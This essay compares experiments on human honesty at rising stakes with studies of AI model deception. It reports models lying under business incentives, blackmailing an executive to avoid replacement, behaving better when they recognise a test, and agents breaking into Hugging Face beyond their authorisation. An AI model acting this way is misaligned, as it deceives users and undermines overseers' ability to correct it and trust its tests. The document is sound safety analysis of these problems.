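Knowing why people feel bad about cheating might help predict how strongly that feeling restrains them at stakes no one has tested. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that moral emotions help people make commitments they could not make by calculation alone. Suppose a shop owner is hiring a manager for a job that pays 30 more than other work, and the manager could steal 100 without being caught. A selfish applicant would steal the money, so an owner who recognised his character would not hire him. An applicant who would feel guilt equivalent to losing 120 would not steal, and would earn the extra 30.

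On this account, honesty can have a strategic origin and still be a sincere motive. People who feel guilt benefit over a lifetime because others trust them, but the manager alone with the cash is honest because stealing would feel terrible, not because she calculates those benefits. Emotions that developed in response to ordinary temptations may not grow in proportion to much larger ones. If the shop later holds 1,000 in cash, guilt equivalent to 120 will no longer be enough to stop her from stealing.

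Frank's argument also requires that people can recognise who is trustworthy. The finalists on *Golden Balls* had little success at this, since cooperators ended up together only slightly more often than they would have by chance. However, finalists could not walk away from an opponent they distrusted, and in Frank's theory trustworthy people benefit mainly by doing so.

*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* applies a similar idea to die rolls. It explains small, believable lies as a compromise between taking as much as possible and wanting to act as a worthwhile partner. People may feel this second desire even when nobody is choosing partners. If its strength reflects what a good reputation is usually worth, a large enough prize could outweigh it.

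### Learning to be honest

Another economist, Herbert Gintis, gave upbringing a larger role. He argued that people learn norms from parents, teachers and others, and come to value following them as an end in itself. They weigh these norms against their other goals, including money, so they can break even a norm they have fully internalized.

One way to look for the effect of upbringing is to compare societies. Gaechter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, ran an anonymous die-roll experiment with 2,568 students from 23 countries. Students were more honest in countries that scored lower on a 2003 index of rule-breaking, which covered corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Participants tended to exaggerate slightly rather than report the number that paid most, according to the World Economic Forum's *People don’t lie as much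 as they could, study finds* (2016).

The students were too young in 2003 to have caused the rule-breaking, so their own dishonesty cannot explain the correlation. It could still have causes other than learning from corrupt surroundings. Countries with little corruption also tend to be richer and have better schools, and earlier generations may have passed on habits that influenced both the institutions and the students. The comparison also does not show whether honest students in these countries would stay honest if much larger sums were at stake.

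Le Maux and colleagues found evidence that people respond to how others behave. They put participants in groups of five and, in some groups, told members after each round what percentage of the other four had reported truthfully. In those groups, 31 percent of participants never lied, compared with 46 percent in the groups without this information.

Telling people how much others lied raised total lying by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, because their reactions depended on what they had expected. Among those who had underestimated how much others lied, lies made up 28 percent of reports with the information and 13 percent without it. Among those who had overestimated it, lies made up 40 percent of reports with the information and 48 percent without it. This effect did not depend noticeably on the size of the payoffs. Learning that others lie more than expected can therefore weaken some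 people's honesty even if the temptation stays the same.

Family life may also shape honesty. The University of Würzburg describes a study in which children from more than 700 families in Cologne and Bonn predicted a die roll and then reported whether they had been right. Children from richer homes were more honest, as were those with warmer parents and more trust in the family. These correlations do not establish that warmth or trust causes honesty, because such families may differ from others in many other ways. Poorer children may also have had equally strong scruples but found the same prize more tempting.

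### Habit, religion and the experimenter

People may follow a rule without believing that breaking it is wrong. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes an experiment in which participants placed 30 balls one at a time and earned less if they obeyed a rule about where to put them. On average, they obeyed it for 22 balls. About a week later, the same people reported private die rolls, and those who had obeyed the rule for more balls reported lower numbers.

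The correlation was −0.29, with 65 participants and a 95 percent interval from about −0.50 to −0.05. Since each die report depends heavily on luck, the true link between obedience and honesty may be stronger. Some honest reports may come from a general tendency to follow instructions. An obedient person might resist a large prize in a laboratory but lie for one that size in business, where nobody has given her an explicit rule.

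Habit could also explain why people are honest about small sums, even if their threshold is not especially high. Someone who tells the truth automatically for $5 may stop to think when the prize is $5,000, and might decide the money is worth a lie. Larger stakes could also have the opposite effect, since Le Maux and colleagues found fewer liars at the higher payoffs. Their participants also lied more in later rounds, so repeated honest reports did not strengthen a habit of honesty in the group as a whole.

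About half of the Bangladeshi trust-game players named fear of punishment in this life or the next as a motive. In the supplier example, a believer would add the punishment she expects to the 90 that the relationship is worth. If she expects a severe enough punishment, no earthly gain will make her cheat. Strategic cooperation can therefore hold at any stakes if someone places unlimited value on the future, and an experiment with a private die could not distinguish this from an unlimited inner aversion to cheating.

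Le Maux and colleagues found that more religious participants lied less, by about 2 percentage points for each step on a ten-point scale. Fear may explain this, but religious people may also have learned stronger norms or cared more about being good.

Concern about the experimenter's opinion is easier to test. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a double-blind version of the Zurich die-roll task, in which even the amount each student took was anonymous, and found slightly more lying than in the ordinary version. Fear of looking dishonest to the experimenter therefore seems to explain only a little of the students' honesty. But the payments were small, and students might worry more about the experimenter's opinion when claiming several hundred francs.

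### Laboratory lies and everyday cheating

If honesty reflects an internalized norm, people who lie in an experiment should also be more likely to cheat elsewhere. Potters and Stoop (2016), in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, tested this with people who had played a mind game in the laboratory. They paid the participants by bank transfer and deliberately overpaid some of them. They then emailed the participants the correct amount and asked whether the payment had arrived.

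People who had claimed more money in the mind game were less likely to report the overpayment. The correlation between cheating in the laboratory and in the field was 0.31, so one accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Luck in the mind game and participants not checking their bank accounts would both weaken the correlation. The two situations were also fairly similar, because the same researchers provided the money both times.

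Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) asked public-transport passengers to play a version of the die-roll task and found that fare dodgers were more likely than ticket holders to report the most profitable outcome. Willingness to risk being caught may explain part of the fare dodging, but the task was private and carried no penalty for cheating, so the result suggests a more general disposition to cheat.

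Both studies compare small temptations in the laboratory with fairly small ones outside it. In the imaginary group of 100, a person's behaviour at €1 would predict their behaviour elsewhere at €1 quite well, but the prediction would often be wrong at €100.

People also partly choose the temptations they face. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* notes that most experimenters assign conditions at random, whereas dishonest people outside the laboratory seek out organisations and industries where cheating is easier. Suppose 10 percent of the population would steal a large sum, and these people are four times as likely as everyone else to apply for a job that offers the chance. They would make up 31 percent of applicants. An experiment could measure the 10 percent correctly and still greatly underestimate how often people in that job would steal.

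## What the human results imply for trained AI systems

Companies that build AI models face much the same problem as the employer choosing a cashier. They can easily test how a model behaves when little depends on it, but customers may give that model access to bank accounts, medical records and company servers. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human writing to produce text. Developers then train them further by reinforcing some responses and discouraging others. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and code.

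The human experiments suggest a hopeful argument about such systems:

1. Some people follow norms of honesty and fairness even when they could secretly gain a large sum by breaking them.
2. Training can give an AI model comparable dispositions.
3. Such a disposition does not depend on the stakes, so good conduct in low-stakes tests is evidence of good conduct in high-stakes use.

This inference draws on two separate fields of research, and its premises need separate support. The first premise, that people can resist fairly large temptations, has some support. Most losers in the San Diego mind game were truthful with $50 at stake, as were almost half of the high-stakes senders in Bangladesh. These results do not show that training produces the same kind of restraint in a model.

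The third premise fails even for some people, since the participants Hilbig and Thielmann called corruptible cheated more as the payoff grew. A developer who sees a model behave well at low stakes cannot tell whether it would behave well at any stakes or only at low ones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), without relying on the human experiments. He distinguishes safe situations, in which misconduct would do limited damage, from dangerous ones, in which an AI would have a real chance to escape human control. Developers can practise only in safe situations and need good conduct to carry over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith treats this as a problem researchers might solve, provided they can rule out models that feign good behaviour and can learn how conduct generalises.

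Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training produces unpredictable goals that happen to fit with good behaviour during training, and that developers would get no second attempt with a system powerful enough to defeat them.

### Whether a sum in a prompt is a stake

A human participant who wins $50 can spend it, but a language model offered $50 in its prompt (its written input) receives nothing. Raising the offer to $5,000 therefore changes only the text of the prompt.

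The stated sum may still affect a model's response. The model may reproduce how people in its training text react to large sums, or consider what the money would mean to the user. It may also respond differently to some numbers for reasons unrelated to money, and such a difference would not be evidence about its honesty.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is imitating people. Some prompts offer money for solving puzzles and others do not, and half of each kind give the model a human persona. If the offer improved performance only with the persona, the model would probably be imitating a person. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes decision tasks in which the experimenters multiply the stated sums by 10, 100 and 1,000. One of its prompts tells the model to act as a human decision maker, so any effect of the larger sums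 could be the model's imitation of human behaviour.

The most extensive results come from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten rounds against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its penalties. If both players cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received 10.

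The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 200 games for each model at each scale, or 10,000 in all. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which choice is better for a player who cares only about minimising penalties, so standard theory predicts no effect.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | How cooperation changed as the numbers grew |
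|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose sharply |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stayed fairly high |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Fell, then recovered |

Every model's behavior changed with the scale of the penalties by more than chance would explain. But these changes don't much resemble the human results, in which stake effects are usually modest and tend to run in the same direction within a game. The largest changes occurred when the penalties were small fractions, such as 0.06 instead of 6. Making the original penalties 1,000 times larger had no consistent effect across models. A greater temptation to defect would not explain why Grok became so much more cooperative.

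Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle small fractions differently because such fractions are rare in training text, or that models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The developers' later training could also matter, as could the parts of the prompt that stayed the same when the penalties changed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Another result makes it doubtful that the cooperation rate measures a norm. Each prompt also described the model as either cooperative or selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when described as selfish, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. If a person behaved this way, an experimenter would suspect that they had misunderstood the game.

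### When honesty costs someone else money

The size of a sum of money may affect a model's answer more when the prompt describes someone other than the model losing it. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty led to a stated loss. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and that person would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by admitting the truth. The model had to choose the honest or the deceptive option.

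The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two Qwen 3 models, Olmo 3 7B and Gemini 3 Flash. When models had to answer immediately, the honest option was more probable about 80 percent of the time, but its probability tended to fall as the cost of honesty rose. This is closer than the prisoner's dilemma results to how a population would behave if each person became dishonest once the temptation was large enough.

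However, the test measures advice, and a model may advise a person facing a large loss to lie but be unlikely to lie itself when acting as an agent. Models also tended to favour the last option, so their measured honesty depended partly on the order of the options.

Asking the models to reason before answering made them more likely to choose honesty. By contrast, the paper cites experiments in which people under time pressure were more honest than people with time to think. Rewording the dilemma or running the model again reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. A single answer at each price is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a threshold.

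"High stakes" can also refer to the harm a situation might cause, even if nobody mentions money. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared ratings of the stakes with deception by Llama-3.3-70B. Deception rose with the stakes in two datasets but fell in a third, where the model could tell an auditor about a possible rule violation. The model may have been more likely to report serious violations, much as people in the lost-wallet study were more likely to contact the owner when the loss was larger. The paper describes the overall relation between stakes and deception as very unclear.

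### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie when they have a reason to. The researchers first gave models tasks that pressured them to state something false, then asked neutral questions about the same facts to establish what the models "believed". They counted a contradiction between the two answers as a lie, which separates lying from ignorance.

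The researchers ran the benchmark, a standard set of 1,500 test questions, on 30 models. They listed lying rates for ten of these, ranging from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but no more honest.

Those models are now old, and some later ones score much better. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post about the benchmark, reports a non-lying rate of 95 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. But evasive answers count as non-lying, so a model can raise its score by avoiding the question more often.

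*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a benchmark that more closely resembles a job with a conflict of interest. A customer-service agent first has to show, in a neutral test, that it knows a customer is entitled to something such as a refund. It then receives private instructions that give the business a reason to deny the claim but don't tell the agent to lie, and talks to a simulated customer.

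Eighteen models each faced this conflict in up to 192 scored conversations. GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53 percent of cases. This suggests that models can differ greatly in how they respond to the same temptation. But some models that rarely lied for the business lied much more often when the instructions told them to. Claude Sonnet 5's lying rate rose from about 2 percent to 37 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from about 13 percent to 87 percent.

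These models' honesty evidently depended partly on their instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found something similar with the die-roll task across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were when they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a general goal between accuracy and profit.

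When people delegate a task by choosing a goal, they can ask for dishonesty without stating a lie, which may make the dishonesty easier to excuse. In later studies, participants wrote instructions for either human agents or language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

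Köbis and colleagues provide evidence about obedience and about people using machines to cheat, but not about the effect of larger prizes. A human agent who refuses to cheat for an employer has a norm of honesty that can override instructions. A model that lies when asked has a much weaker norm, even if no bribe would make it lie.

### Whether good conduct without pressure predicts conduct under it

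*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when tests go from easy to harder. The benchmark contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one is neutral and the other adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. For example, an agent might have to report that it could not download a file, once as part of routine work and once after a warning that failure could lead to its replacement.

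All nine models deceived more often in the versions with an inducement, by about 42 percentage points on average. A rank correlation of their published rates would show whether the models that were most honest in the neutral version were also the most honest under inducement. A value of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders had no overall relation.

| Type of task | Average deception, neutral | Average deception, induced | Rank correlation across the nine models |
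|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting results from tools | 10% | 51% | 0.48 |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | 0.63 |
| Long tasks with several steps | 31% | 87% | −0.10 |

With only nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.70 to be statistically significant. The first two correlations are still large enough to suggest that neutral tests provide some information about behavior under inducement, but in the long tasks they provided almost none. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3 percent in the neutral test to nearly 100 percent under inducement, while Claude Opus 5's rose from 58 to 83 percent. However, many rates under inducement were close to 100 percent, which makes the ranking of models there less meaningful.

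Xu and colleagues conclude that baseline honesty and resistance to inducement are distinct. This counts against the third premise, although they compared tasks with and without an inducement and did not vary its size. A model might break a norm for the slightest incentive and behave no worse when offered a much larger one.

Results also vary between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 lied in about 2 percent of the KnownLieBench conversations with a business incentive, but its deception rates in *DecepEval* ranged from 36 to 79 percent when there was an inducement. The benchmarks define deception differently and use different AI models as judges, which may explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise if the model tells customers the truth about refunds but misreports its own failures. People can be similarly inconsistent, which is one reason honesty in the laboratory only moderately predicts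 honesty elsewhere.

### Fear of exposure and evaluation awareness

People may be honest in an experiment because they suspect someone can check their reports. Models may behave well because the prompt looks like a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. In both cases, the good behavior may not continue when no one is observing.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it said the situation was a test.

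The difference is large but does not by itself show that recognising a test caused the better conduct. The researchers did not randomly assign the model's judgements about whether a scenario was a test or real, and whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. The scenario also left the agent few ways other than blackmail to avoid replacement. At the time, Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

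OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, provided stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to consider written rules against covert action before responding. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

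This is a large improvement, and it supports the idea that training can change a model's conduct beyond the examples it practised on. But the models often mentioned being tested in their written reasoning, and did so more often after the training. Further experiments indicated that recognising a test reduced covert action and that failing to recognise one increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, in which case the improvement would be smaller in real use.

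The problem could become worse as researchers raise the stakes, because a dramatic opportunity can make a scenario look artificial. If *q* is the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, the researchers observe

misconduct rate = *q* × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − *q*) × rate when it does not.

Suppose that in a modest scenario a model misbehaves in 6.5 percent of runs when it recognises a test and in 55 percent when it takes the situation as real. If it recognises one test in five, researchers would observe misconduct in about 45 percent of runs. Now suppose that in a more dramatic scenario the second rate rises to 75 percent and the first stays the same, but the model recognises four tests in five. The observed rate would fall to about 20 percent. Researchers could conclude that higher stakes made the model safer, even though it now misbehaves more often when it takes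 the situation as real.

When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements from one to four in *DecepEval*, Claude Opus 5's deception fell from 59 to 19 percent and its refusals rose from 24 to 57 percent. They suggest that several inducements together made the attempt to elicit deception more obvious. If so, this would be the counterpart of Kajackaite and Gneezy's explanation for why lying in the die-roll task did not increase with the stakes, in which fear of exposure offsets the greater temptation. A customer or employer who offered only one subtle incentive would not trigger the same caution.

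But the parallel with human fear is only partial. A model may behave well in a test without expecting punishment, because training has reinforced ethical answers to prompts that look like ethical tests. A model that recognises a test could even behave worse, if it treats the situation as a game in which nobody gets hurt. Some senders in the Bangladeshi experiment may have excused lying in the same way.

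KnownLieBench offers a little evidence about detection by someone other than the developer. Less trusting customers were more likely to check an agent's statements. They detected about 72 percent of the lies that the 11 most frequently lying models told under the business incentive, compared with 32 percent for the most trusting customers. The models lied to both groups at about the same rate, but nobody told them how suspicious the customer was, so the risk of being caught may have had no chance to deter them.

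Researchers studying people can use the mind game to make a lie impossible to prove. They can't give a model a similar guarantee that it isn't being tested, because any prompt could come from a researcher. Developers can try to make tests more realistic or compare them with records of ordinary use, but those records contain few of the opportunities that worry developers most.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

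In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in after communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

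These incidents show that agents can do serious harm by acting outside their instructions, but not that larger stakes eroded a norm they would otherwise have followed. To show that, researchers would have to find that the same agents behaved well in the same situation when they had less to gain. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That looks more like pursuing a task in a setting that training did not adequately cover than abandoning a norm because the stakes were higher.

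Some agents may also have treated real systems as part of the exercise, or failed to apply a rule they followed in more familiar situations. A person in an unfamiliar job can make the same mistake, though most people would recognise that breaking into another company requires permission.

The explanation makes little difference to the damage to the affected companies, but it matters more to developers. Training a model to resist larger temptations would not help if the model did not recognise that it was breaking a rule. In that case, developers would need to teach it which systems and actions lie outside its authority, and limit its access in case that training fails.

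### How models differ from people

Human honesty draws on guilt, upbringing and lasting relationships. Models learn from text by people with these emotions and relationships but do not have the same history themselves. That text also contains many examples of people lying successfully and explaining why they had to.

Further training can make a model more or less honest. The KnownLieBench researchers report that training aimed at honesty reduced lying under a business incentive, while training that favoured the company did not significantly increase it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that training on examples of bad behaviour can lead a model to contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Together with the results from Apollo Research and OpenAI, these studies show that training can change honesty substantially, but not that it creates an aversion to lying that grows with the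 temptation.

Copies of one model also share flaws in a way that people do not. Suppose a company gives 100 employees access to a large sum, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of stealing it. About ten will probably steal, and there is almost no chance that they all will. Now suppose the company instead uses 100 copies of one model, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a flaw that makes it steal in this situation. The expected number of thefts is still ten, but most likely either none of the copies will steal or all of them will.

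Real copies of an AI system don't all act the same way, because chance and different inputs affect what each one does. In the OpenAI evaluation, 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and about 500 did not. But copies that share information may spread a bad decision much faster than separate employees would.

Researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than a person. Only 30 senders played for the high stakes in Bangladesh, while *DecepEval* and KnownLieBench each put every model through more than 1,000 runs. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent runs, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.1 percent. That risk is small for a single decision, but at that rate a model could misbehave 10,000 times in 10 million uses. The calculation also applies only to situations like those in the test.

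Developers can also examine a model's internal workings in more detail than any experimenter can examine a human participant's. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes a small test of this kind, with two models and 16 scenarios. When the customer asked the question, a signal related to the customer's entitlement was similar under honest and deceptive instructions. When the model answered, the signal was weaker under deceptive instructions. The researchers caution against treating the signal as a measure of belief or intention.

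A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect but may not reveal its decision. Yuan and colleagues removed any part of the reasoning that revealed the answer, then asked another model to predict the recommendation from the rest. It identified about 97 percent of the honest recommendations but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones, little better than guessing. A developer reading the same reasoning might not realize that the model was about to recommend a lie.

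When tests reveal a problem, developers can retrain the model and test it again, whereas an employer can only accept an employee's character or hire someone else. But repeatedly retraining a model until it passes the same kinds of test may teach it to recognise those tests instead of making it more honest. Keeping some tests out of training reduces this risk, provided the model cannot recognise them by their style.

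The hardest cases to test are those that only a very capable AI system would face. A person who lies for six months' income cannot copy themselves onto other computers, disable the people supervising them or act in thousands of places at once. Developers cannot safely give a model a real chance to do these things, and a more capable model may more easily recognise a simulated chance.
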